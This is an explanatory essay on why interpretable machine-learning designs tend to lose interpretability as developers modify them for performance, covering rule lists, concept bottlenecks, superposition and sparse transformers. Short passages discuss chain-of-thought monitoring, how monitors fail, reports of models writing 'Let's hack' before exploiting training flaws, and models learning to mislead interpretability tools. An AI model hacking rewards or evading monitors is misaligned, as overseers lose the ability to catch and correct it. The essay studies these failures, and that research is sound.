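# How interpretable model designs lose their interpretability when developers modify them for performance

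## What makes a model design interpretable, and how are designs improved?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as an x-ray or a question, into an output, such as a diagnosis or an answer. The strongest models today are neural networks, and people can look up every number inside one and still not know why it gives a particular answer. So researchers have also built models that people can follow. Some are short lists of rules, and some are formulas with few terms. Others are neural networks with a middle layer of named concepts. Developers then modify these designs to make them more accurate, faster or cheaper to run, and a change that raises accuracy can make the model harder to follow.

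### Architecture and weights

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies an activation function, a fixed rule that transforms the sum before it goes to the next layer. One common rule replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Under that rule, a neuron that receives 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and −1, gets a sum of −2 and outputs 0. The first layer receives the network's input, and the last layer produces its output, such as the label "cat" or the next word of a sentence.

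A network's architecture specifies how many layers and neurons it has, which activation function the neurons use, and which parts feed which. Developers choose the architecture before training. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design this training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that the network learns. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations, which are the numbers that neurons output for a given input, to the program's variables. In this analogy, the architecture is the hardware, which developers can try to design so that the program is easier to decipher.

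Some facts that bear on interpretability follow from a model's architecture alone. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the computation runs through the layers once, from first to last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as text the model has written. Long reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer.

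Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified this observation as opaque serial depth, the longest run of consecutive computation a model can do without passing through readable text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a version that developers can calculate before training from the architecture, the training recipe and how they plan to run the model. Ordinary later training does not change this value, but it can change what the model writes in its chain of thought, which depends on the weights. The architecture can therefore force long reasoning through text but cannot ensure that people will understand the text.

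### Interpretable by design and after-the-fact interpretability

A complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years fits into four lines, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints in full:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
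- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with one prior offence meets none of the list's conditions, so the model predicts no arrest, and he can check this himself. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list makes errors at about the same rates as COMPAS. COMPAS is a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, and the US justice system uses it in bail and parole decisions.

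No person wrote these rules. An algorithm called CORELS found them by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule must remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Brevity, which here stands in for readability, is part of what the algorithm optimises. The resulting lists can also be very stable: in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), CORELS had only age and prior convictions to work with and returned the same list on all ten divisions of the data.

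A model is interpretable by design when its developers built it so that people can read some part of its computation directly. In the arrest model, people can read all of it. Large neural networks are at the other extreme. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, has about a trillion weights, according to Hugging Face's training guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Individual neurons in such networks are also hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues mention one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Many researchers attribute this mixture to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

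For such a model, people fall back on after-the-fact interpretability, which tries to explain a model after it has been trained, whatever its design. In the most popular family of methods, researchers train a second, small network to rewrite the first network's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This rewriting loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a version rewritten using 16 million features, and GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The methods are improving, though, and neurons may be easier to interpret than they seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's own neurons give as sparse a description as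 the rewritten features do, and used them to trace which neurons produce a given behaviour.

Rudin objects in principle to explaining models after they are built. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs. Even where an explanation matches the model's predictions, it can give the wrong reasons for them. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model does not use race.

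Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that rule lists, decision trees and linear formulas are not inherently interpretable. His strictest test is whether a person could take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A rule list that passes this test with three rules would fail it with three thousand, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow than the longer list. Sankaran (2024) warns in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* that linear models also become unwieldy once they have many terms. A design can therefore lose its interpretability just by growing, even if it remains the same type of model.

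### Three meanings of interpretability

Lipton argued that the word "interpretable" covers several distinct ideas. Three of them matter for the cases in later sections, and a design can have one without the others.

**The parts have meanings that people can state.** Researchers measured this for SoLU, an activation function that Elhage and colleagues designed to give neurons clearer meanings. People looked at what makes a neuron respond, without knowing which kind of model it came from, and the researchers counted the neurons for which a person quickly found a clear hypothesis. This is a modest standard compared with that of another team, which used two papers and seven lines of evidence to establish that a handful of neurons in a vision model detect curves.

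**Changing a part of the model changes the output as the part's meaning predicts.** Researchers measure this property in concept bottleneck models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) studies a design in which a network first predicts human-named concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space in a knee x-ray, and then grades the arthritis from those concepts alone. A radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that value, and the model recalculates the grade. Naming the concepts does not guarantee that corrections will affect the grade. If a network predicts the concepts and the grade in parallel from the same x-ray, correcting a concept leaves the grade unchanged, even when the other concept predictions are accurate, because the grade does not depend on the concepts.

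Being able to edit a model has practical value. Sankaran describes a model for sorting pneumonia patients that rated people with asthma as less likely to die. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Because the model was editable, its developers could remove the association before anyone used it.

**An overseer can foresee or catch bad behaviour.** For language models that reason in text, monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, mainly from its chain of thought. The overseer, or monitor, is often another AI system that reads the text and flags anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues report that models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training. Monitoring can work even if the chain of thought is incomplete, as long as it contains enough to reveal the misbehaviour.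 *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the text may omit information the monitor needs, the text may present that information in a form readers can't easily understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear text. A better monitor can fix the third problem but can't recover information missing from the text.

Results from these three lines of work do not share a common scale. Making a network's neurons easier to label does not necessarily make the network easier to correct or police.

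### The development loop

Developers mostly improve models by trial and error. They try many changes and keep those that raise measured performance, often without knowing why the changes work. The alternative is deliberate design, in which developers base changes on an understanding of how the model works, but its merits are disputed. Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts openly available models, described how it used trial and error to develop SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights. The team starts from a baseline, an existing design that works. It makes one change, trains a test model and compares the result with the baseline. If the change helps, the team adds it to the baseline before testing the next one. Families of models also develop this way. Meta started Llama 3 from Llama 2, and Kimi K2 started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3.

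The comparison uses a few numbers, including the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct ones (lower is better), and the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The guide relies on such numbers more than on intuition, which can be wrong. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like excellent training material.

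Software agents can now run the loop too. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, had an AI coding agent work on training a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to adopt the method, and wrote that it works for any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate".

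Developers usually leave interpretability out when they compare model designs. Under Hugging Face's rule, a team keeps a change if it improves the abilities the team is aiming for, or if it brings some other benefit with an acceptable loss of performance. Hugging Face's examples of other benefits are speed, memory and stability. The activation function is one of the things to vary, so a team following the rule could replace one that keeps neurons readable with one that does not, and its results would not show the difference. As Lipton noted, the usual measures are calculated from only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so two models that give the same answers get the same score however different they are inside. Interpretability also takes more work to measure. Every training run produces a loss figure, but a person has to judge what a neuron means.

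Some research on interpretable models selects for interpretability as well as accuracy. CORELS penalizes every rule in a model, and Koh and colleagues chose jointly trained models with the highest task accuracy among those that still predicted the concepts well. But Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, surveyed models descended from the concept bottleneck and found that most evaluations and training objectives still focused on accuracy.

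### Side channels

Those descendants all have a side channel, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the part people can read. Several of the later cases have one too.

Debot and Marra use a toy model that recognises cats. It detects two concepts, whiskers and a tail, and combines them with a simple formula to make a prediction. Foxes have both, so the model makes mistakes. Suppose a developer adds a side channel, a single unlabelled neuron that runs from the image straight to the formula. Training can make that neuron carry the answer itself, 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else, and give it all the weight in the formula. Accuracy goes up, so the development loop keeps the change. The model still reports whiskers and a tail correctly, but they no longer affect the prediction, and a user who corrects one of them won't change it. This is the extreme case; in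 practice a model may rely on its side channel a little or a lot, and an accuracy score doesn't show how much.

When developers start from an interpretable design and keep the changes that improve its performance score, does the model tend to become impossible for people to interpret? If so, is that because performance and interpretability conflict, or only because the score didn't measure interpretability?

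## Who made the argument, and what does it claim?

The argument comes from an online discussion in November 2019 about whether interpretability research would make AI safer or mainly make it more powerful. It began with a post by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The post described how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Hubinger warned readers that the post was only his interpretation. Olah replied that it was pretty accurate, and that many of the ideas came from a wider circle of researchers.

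### Olah's case for deliberate design

Olah hoped that interpretability would change how people build AI. He thought that with better tools for looking inside models, researchers could replace trial and error with deliberate design and would learn more about how their models might fail.

Hubinger relays Olah's analogy about bridges. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood might not realise that a bigger bridge calls for extra caution. After watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, that person would find a bridge without such an analysis alarming. Olah thought the same could happen in AI. Developers find it normal to know nothing about how their models work inside, but if they came to understand even part of a model, they might start to worry about the rest.

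Researchers had more incentive to improve performance than to explain models, because they won jobs and promotions mostly with papers that set a new best score on a benchmark. Olah had founded an academic journal, Distill, partly to give researchers credit for explaining models. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace circuits that nobody had designed.

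People who understand their models better can also make them more powerful, perhaps before anyone knows how to make them safe. Olah accepted this objection but bet that the benefits would outweigh the risk. For him the main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many architectures and keeps the ones that score best. If it could, AI would advance faster, but people would understand more of what they were building. Otherwise, interpretability would not speed up progress, and researchers could still use it to check finished models for faults.

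### Theorists and experimenters

Olah's reasoning leaves out a third outcome, in which interpretability research helps trial and error without replacing it. A commenter on the post described how this could happen, using a model in which researchers range from theorists, who try to explain how AI works at a deep level, to experimenters, who combine some theory with a lot of trial and error to raise benchmark scores. The commenter places interpretability researchers closer to the theorists than most of the field.

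If the theorists get more support and explain the best current models, this is good for safety at first. The experimenters then learn from the explanations which architectures, settings and training methods are worth trying. With fewer options to search, they soon produce a better model. They still find it largely by trial and error, so nobody quite understands it, and the field now has a good explanation of a model that is no longer the best. The commenter was not sure whether this would leave people better or worse off, and asked whether this picture of the field was too coarse to tell.

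Some later history fits the first half of this story, in which theorists explain what experimenters have already found. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a post from August 2023, points out that researchers mostly use interpretability to explain phenomena someone has already discovered. One example is grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. Researchers saw this happen before they looked inside the networks. Similarly, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words correctly, but Google's Imagen could two months later, without any contribution from interpretability.

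There is less evidence that experimenters use what the theorists find. Hyena, a 2023 architecture meant to handle much longer texts, may be an example. Its designers cited interpretability research, including Anthropic's work on induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. But a citation does not show how much that research contributed to the design.

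In the commenter's account, theorists would lag in understanding the best models even if each new model were as easy to explain as the last, because they start later. They would catch up if progress slowed. The claim about interpretable designs goes further, because it says that the modifications damage the design itself. For example, a concept bottleneck with a large side channel stays hard to correct through its concepts however long researchers study it.

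### How well does understanding compete with trial and error?

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, recommended the view that people build useful things by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately. On this view, things put together at random either fail or have unintended side effects. Shah wrote that random combination only seems to work well in AI because people do not see all the failed attempts.

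Olah was less confident that understanding would win, at least soon. He called the existing methods "formidable competitors", even though a typical experiment answers only one or two yes-or-no questions, such as whether the loss went up or down compared with the baseline. A researcher who understood the resulting model could learn far more from the same experiment.

His team, for example, found a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curves and shapes in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. This suggested that a developer who wanted the network to handle such shapes better could add neurons there. While the team spent a good deal of time reaching that idea, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

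Shah and Olah can both be right. Most changes may fail, as Shah says, but trial and error may still win if each attempt is quick. Most of the experiments Karpathy's coding agent ran brought no improvement, but the whole series took only two days. Deliberate design has to beat the best of those attempts, which is harder than beating an average one. The best example Olah could name of understanding helping was an analysis that traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to one operation in the networks. He found it striking that this work did more to make models do what their developers intended than to raise a benchmark score.

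Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that "understanding" here could mean either knowing what a particular trained model's weights and activations are doing or knowing why a certain architecture or training method works well. He expected the first kind to help safety a great deal and the second to help mainly with performance. He thought researchers would acquire the second kind anyway, because those who had it would outcompete those relying on automated search, but that the first kind might never come unless people like Olah made it a priority.

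Byrnes's distinction implies that deliberate design is not enough to keep a model interpretable, because a developer could have a sound reason for every part of an architecture and still not know what the network learned. The developer also has to understand the trained model, or at least the part that people are supposed to read.

Olah answered that many people expect the first kind of understanding to produce the second. He had asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. He concluded that interpretability research would grow much faster once it could help with this, and that it would then also speed up AI progress. The interviews also suggest, as the commenter supposed, that the experimenters would use the theorists' findings mainly where those findings raise performance.

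Raymond Arnold, who posts on the forum as Raemon, worried that partial understanding might be worse than none. He suggested that opaque methods might never produce general intelligence, while moderately well-understood designs might produce it without being reliable enough to be safe. Hubinger doubted the claim about opaque methods, since evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search. Shah objected that Arnold's scenario needed several extra assumptions, including that there is a level of understanding at which people can build capable but unsafe systems and that the field has not yet reached it. He added that if the scenario were true, the best course might be to race through the dangerous stage or to do the research in secret. Arnold still gave the scenario a moderate probability. Like the commenter's model, it assumes that developers understand AI well enough to improve it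 but not well enough to explain the result.

Deliberate design has not replaced trial and error since then. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with Olah and others, wrote in 2025 that Olah likes to say AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth but cannot predict the exact structure that results.

The idea has new backers. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which criticises the expensive trial and error of current practice. Goodfire wants to see what a model would learn from each training example and choose which parts it keeps. For example, a model trained on simple maths worked through in a pirate's voice learns both the maths and the voice, and Goodfire would keep only the maths. Just deleting the pirate part of each update fails, because the network still learns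 the voice another way, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms can learn selectively. So far they work for relatively simple behaviours, and the company calls its techniques early. They act on what a model learns during training, so they would not stop a developer from changing the architecture in a way that makes the next model harder to interpret.

### The claim in five premises

Nobody in the 2019 discussion set out the whole argument about interpretable designs. It can be written as five premises:

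1. Someone builds a design that people can interpret.
2. Other developers adopt the design and modify it.
3. They keep the changes that improve performance, whatever the effect on interpretability.
4. Changes that improve performance tend to reduce interpretability.
5. Nobody restores the interpretability that is lost.

If all five are true, after enough changes the best-performing versions of the design will be much harder to interpret than the original. All five are empirical, although the first also depends on what counts as interpretable.

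**An interpretable design exists.** This premise would be false if the original design only looked interpretable. For example, if correcting a network's named concepts never changed its answers, later developers could not have destroyed the ability to change them that way. Any test of the argument must therefore measure the original design's interpretability, using the same definition that researchers apply to the modified versions.

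**Others adopt and modify it.** Many interpretable designs may never be adopted and modified. If developers ignore a design because it performs badly, or drop it for an unrelated one, the field ends up with models that are hard to interpret, but not because anyone modified an interpretable design. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* recounts a history of such replacements. Computer-vision programs used to look for features that researchers had designed by hand, and in the 2010s networks that learned their own features displaced them. Later, language researchers gave up increasingly complex architectures for the transformer, which was simpler and more general. The premise would be false if interpretable designs usually disappeared by replacement, or if developers used them unchanged.

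**Developers select for performance alone.** Hugging Face's rule for keeping a change fits this premise. *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search* (2021) reports the same pattern in automated architecture search, which had been topping leaderboards while researchers paid little attention to finding interpretable architectures. It proposes a search that scores both accuracy and a stand-in measure of interpretability, so developers can choose not to select for performance alone. The premise would be false of any team that measures interpretability at each step and rejects changes that harm it too much.

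**Useful changes tend to reduce interpretability.** This is the most doubtful premise and the one the argument depends on most. It allows for some changes that preserve or improve interpretability, as long as the losses outweigh the gains over a long series of changes. Interpretability can fall even if it doesn't conflict with performance. When a design starts out unusually interpretable and developers select only for performance, it can become less interpretable simply because few of the possible changes preserve that property. Researchers could falsify the premise by following a design through many successful modifications and finding that its interpretability held steady or rose.

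Olah expected better models to be easier to interpret over a wide range of capability. As Hubinger describes Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need. Stronger models have clearer concepts. For instance, InceptionV1 was more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier image network. Olah thought this trend would continue until about human level, after which models would start to use concepts that are still clear but alien to people.

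Measurements give this some support. *How transparency changed over time*, an overview of the evidence, cites a study of how well the internal detectors of four image networks matched objects and other concepts that people had labelled. ResNet, a very deep network, matched best, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. A separate comparison of rule-producing algorithms gave mixed results. Among equally accurate algorithms, the recent SIRUS was the most interpretable at predicting quantities, but at sorting cases into categories, the newest algorithm was less interpretable than two older ones. The overview concludes that interpretability shows no clear trend over time.

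These results count against a general rule that better models are harder to interpret. They are weaker evidence about designs that began as interpretable. Nobody designed AlexNet to be interpretable, so its successors had little interpretability to lose. The image study also measured only whether parts of a network have meanings people can state, not whether people can use those parts to correct the network's answers.

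**Nobody restores what is lost.** Repairs would refute this premise only if they kept up with the damage from continued development. Either developers would have to rebuild the readable part, or after-the-fact methods would have to explain each new version before the next one replaced it. Those methods were slow in 2019. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year later, wrote that Olah's team had learned real things about the inside of networks, but by inspecting all the weights and neurons by hand, which he did not expect to work for much larger models.

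Chris Potts is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues against sceptics who think that explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so he thinks they should be easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Automation may also help, and Goodfire expects AI agents that do interpretability research to become very capable. But the same kind of agent can also run the experiments that produce new models, so it is unclear whether explanations will catch up. Goodfire also reports that the meanings of a model's parts drift during a single training run, so the tools for reading them can go out of date.

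### A strong form and a weak form

The premises support two different conclusions. The weaker one is that designs lose their interpretability by default, unless someone guards against it, for example by measuring interpretability and rejecting changes that reduce it. The stronger one is that the loss is nearly inevitable, because safeguards either fail to preserve interpretability or reduce performance so much that developers abandon them.

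If designs often stay interpretable when nobody is trying to keep them so, that counts against the weak form. If a design stays interpretable because its developers protected it, that fits the weak form's prediction, but it counts against the strong form if the model also remains competitive. If well-designed safeguards keep failing, the strong form becomes more likely.

*DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* comes close to the strong form of the argument. It predicts that interpretability will fail, as will the limits people design into architectures. Its history of learned features beating handmade ones is relevant because people also impose readable layers on networks. But that history also includes the transformer, a simpler design that beat more complicated ones, so a long run of improvements does not always end in a more complicated architecture.

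*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* gives a more practical reason for pessimism. Developers can push a network towards some property that makes it easier to read, such as sparsity, in which only a few of its parts or connections are in use. A gentle push leaves the network about as messy as before, while pushing hard enough for the sparsity to be useful makes training take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. No competitive developer would use that much more computing power to keep a model interpretable. The post doesn't make the strong form of the argument, since it allows that researchers might find a setting between the two that makes a network usefully more interpretable without severely weakening it.

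*How transparency changed over time* describes a small case in which researchers ran an architecture search for models that analyse genetic sequences. The search rewarded both accuracy and model weights that agreed with what experts already knew about the sequences. The models kept their accuracy and became much more interpretable when the reward for agreement was weighted between 0.001 and 1. Accuracy fell when the weighting was above 1, and the models were less interpretable when it was below 0.001.

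The result favours the weak form, since interpretability improved once the search selected for it, and accuracy did not fall over a wide range of settings. But the researchers could only do this because experts already knew what some of the weights should look like. Developers of large language models lack this knowledge and must choose a substitute measure, which a model can learn to satisfy without becoming easier to understand. Olah and his co-authors had warned of this danger before the 2019 discussion, saying that a model trained to look right through an interpretability tool may learn to mislead the people using it.

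## Why would better performance cost interpretability?

A team that keeps only the changes that raise a model's score also gets whatever tends to come with a higher score. The fourth premise of the argument is that this usually includes a loss of interpretability, though the definitions of accuracy and readability don't guarantee one. Whether there is a loss, and how large it is, depends on the kind of model, the data and how the team searches for changes.

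### What a performance score selects

Suppose a team tries many changes to an interpretable design. Each change has a performance gain g and an effect on interpretability i, and either can be negative. Let the gains follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The effects on interpretability have mean m, standard deviation s, and correlation r with the gains. The team doesn't measure i and keeps a change if g exceeds a threshold t.

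If i depends on g in a straight line, changes with gain g have an average effect of m + r·s·g. The average effect of a kept change is then m plus r·s times the average gain of the kept changes. For a bell curve this comes to

m + r · s · φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)),

where φ(t) is the height of the curve at t and 1 − Φ(t) is the share of changes with gains above t.

As an illustration, let m = 0, s = 1 and r = −0.3, so that changes do no harm to interpretability on average, but those that improve performance are somewhat more likely to harm it. With t = 0, the team keeps half of the changes it tries. Their average gain is 0.80 and their average effect on interpretability is −0.24, so ten of them have an expected total effect of −2.4. With t = 1, the team keeps only 16% of changes, and their average effect on interpretability is −0.46.

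With a stricter threshold, each kept change reduces interpretability more, but the team needs fewer changes to reach the same performance. When m = 0, the two effects cancel, so each unit of performance gained lowers interpretability by 0.3 units whatever the threshold.

These are averages, and individual designs vary a lot. If all the quantities follow bell curves and the changes are independent, about one design in five would be more interpretable after ten kept changes than at the start, and fewer than one in a hundred would be after a hundred kept changes. A design that stays interpretable through a few modifications is therefore weak evidence against the premise.

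If m and r are both zero, the formula gives zero at every threshold. Some designs become easier to follow and others harder, but there is no drift. So developers ignoring interpretability can explain a drift only if m or r is also negative.

A negative r means that performance and interpretability conflict, while a negative m means that an arbitrary change tends to reduce interpretability, which is plausible for a design that someone carefully arranged to be readable. With m = −0.1 and r = 0, ten kept changes reduce interpretability by one unit even though it doesn't conflict with performance. A positive r could offset a negative m. With m = −0.1 and r = 0.2, the average kept change at t = 0 improves interpretability by 0.06.

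Few teams measure both performance and interpretability for each change, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports both for seven design choices in a language model called Steerling. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. Just before Steerling predicts a word, its computation passes through a layer of about 34,000 named concepts and 101,000 unnamed ones that the model learns for itself. A separate residual carries whatever information the concepts miss.

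The team measured interpretability in two ways. The first measure is the share of the prediction that comes through the concepts, named or unnamed, rather than the residual. For the second, another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the words that a named concept promotes match its label. The tests used models with about a billion weights.

| Change tested | Effect on performance | Effect on interpretability | Adopted? |
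|---|---|---|---|
| Process text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of 32 | Better | None | Yes |
| Hide more of the text as training goes on | Very slightly better | None that lasted | Yes |
| Add more unnamed concepts | None | None | No |
| Compress the unnamed concepts | None, but this part becomes about 15 times smaller in the full model | Share through concepts falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | Yes |
| Remove the residual | Clearly worse | Share through concepts rises to 1.0 | No |
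| Stop supplying correct named concepts during training | None | Label rating falls from 3.7 to 2.6 | No |
| Stop supplying target values for the unnamed concepts | Slightly worse | Share through concepts rises slightly | No |

Only two of the seven choices changed both performance and interpretability, and each improved one and worsened the other. This fits a negative correlation, but seven choices in one model can't establish one.

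The sixth row shows how interpretability can be lost through neglect. Performance was the same whether or not the team kept supplying correct concepts, so a team that looked only at performance would have had no reason to choose the more readable model. In the fourth row, the team gave up some interpretability to make the model cheaper to run. Developers select for cost as well as accuracy, so a change that doesn't affect accuracy can still reduce interpretability if it is made to cut costs.

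### How one change can undo a design

The selection formula adds up many small effects, so it suits properties that can decline gradually, such as the share of neurons with a clear meaning. Other properties depend on every part of the design. In a concept bottleneck, people can rely on the concepts to account for the whole answer only if every path to the output runs through them. A single side channel removes that assurance, even if all the other changes were harmless.

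Suppose that each kept change independently has a 0.1 probability of opening a side channel. The probability that the bottleneck is still intact after n changes is then 0.9ⁿ, which is less than a half after seven changes and 0.12 after twenty, the number that Karpathy's coding agent found in two days. If the probability per change were 0.01, the bottleneck would still be intact after twenty changes with probability 0.82. The result therefore depends heavily on the probability per change, which would differ between designs.

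Selecting changes for accuracy can raise the share that open a side channel, because side channels often improve accuracy. Suppose 5% of the changes a team tries would open one, and the team keeps 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Almost 10% of the changes it keeps would then open a side channel.

Steerling's residual is a side channel that its developers knew about and kept. Removing it lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, from 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing among the four endings would score 0.25, so the model lost almost half its advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues judged the loss too large and did not know how it would grow in a bigger model.

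However, an open side channel may carry little information. Steerling's training penalises a large residual and sometimes switches the residual off. In the full model, 88% of a prediction's strength comes through the concepts. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that people can read from labels is smaller.

Developers can also see this kind of side channel in the architecture and remove it, so the damage is easier to detect and reverse than the calculation implies. But removing it also removes the performance gain, and by then the team may be comparing every new version with the higher score.

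### What a restriction costs

The models that people can read are a subset of all the models a given architecture can produce, so the best readable model can't perform better than the best model overall. A team that insists on readability can therefore at most tie with a team that doesn't, provided both find their best model.

This is true of any restriction, and the gap could be large, small or zero. In neural networks, the main reason to expect a gap is superposition.

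In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout in an image. In one experiment, the network had to store five features of varying importance in two numbers. Two numbers define a plane, and the network could represent each feature as a direction in it.

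When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon around its centre.

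Packing features this way causes interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and at −0.81 along the other two. The network's activation function sets negative values to zero, and a small fixed subtraction removes the 0.31, so the network can recover a feature cleanly when it is the only one active.

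The network can make an error when two features are present at once. If the two aren't neighbours, each partly cancels the other and registers at only 0.19, while the absent feature between them registers at 0.62. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the rest, two or more of the five occur together in only about 8% of cases. The network makes mistakes in those cases but gains three extra features. If the features were common, the mistakes would outweigh the gain.

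This arrangement can extend to large numbers of directions. An n-dimensional space can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 inputs. The straightforward method needs two neurons per input, so the network could handle only 20 inputs that way. When inputs were often nonzero, each neuron handled one input and was easy to interpret. As nonzero inputs became rarer, neurons began to share inputs, and when only one in a thousand inputs was nonzero, every neuron handled many. The architecture stayed the same throughout and allowed a readable solution, but when nonzero inputs were rare, training produced a less readable one because it had a lower error.

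The same reasoning applies to a language model that stores more features than it has neurons because doing so lowers its loss. If a developer keeps the size and architecture fixed but forces each neuron to have one meaning, the model must drop some features and its loss will rise. Adding neurons may not end the conflict, since there is no obvious limit to the number of useful features. Each finer distinction the model learns lowers the loss slightly, so training can fill the new neurons with mixtures of features too. SoLU was an attempt to discourage such mixtures.

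This argument assumes that mixed neurons exist because they improve performance, but some may exist for other reasons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result about networks that start with random weights, as nearly all do. Some features begin on the same neuron by chance, and training can leave them there even when the network has more neurons than features. Separating those features would not reduce performance.

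Superposition also affects some features more than others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are best suited to superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions of their own. But training gives a feature a clean direction because doing so reduces the loss, and an overseer may care about a feature that seldom affects the loss, such as a sign of deception that appears in one conversation in a million.

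Whether pursuing a higher score reduces interpretability also depends on what the score measures. In the toy networks, superposition made it more than three times as easy to cause errors with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, because an attacker could exploit the interference. A team that selected for resistance to such attacks might therefore reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far any of these results extend to full-sized networks.

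OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured how one restriction affects a language model's performance and interpretability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a given task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. For example, to close quoted text with the right quotation mark, one model used two neurons and one attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. The researchers could describe every connection involved.

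With the total number of weights fixed, making the models sparser made them easier to interpret but worse at predicting text, as expected from the constraint argument. Making them larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. Developers can therefore avoid part of the loss in accuracy by using larger models, but this requires the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power that pessimists about sparsity point to. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce that increase, since many of the neurons in their models never activate, but they doubt that such models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones.

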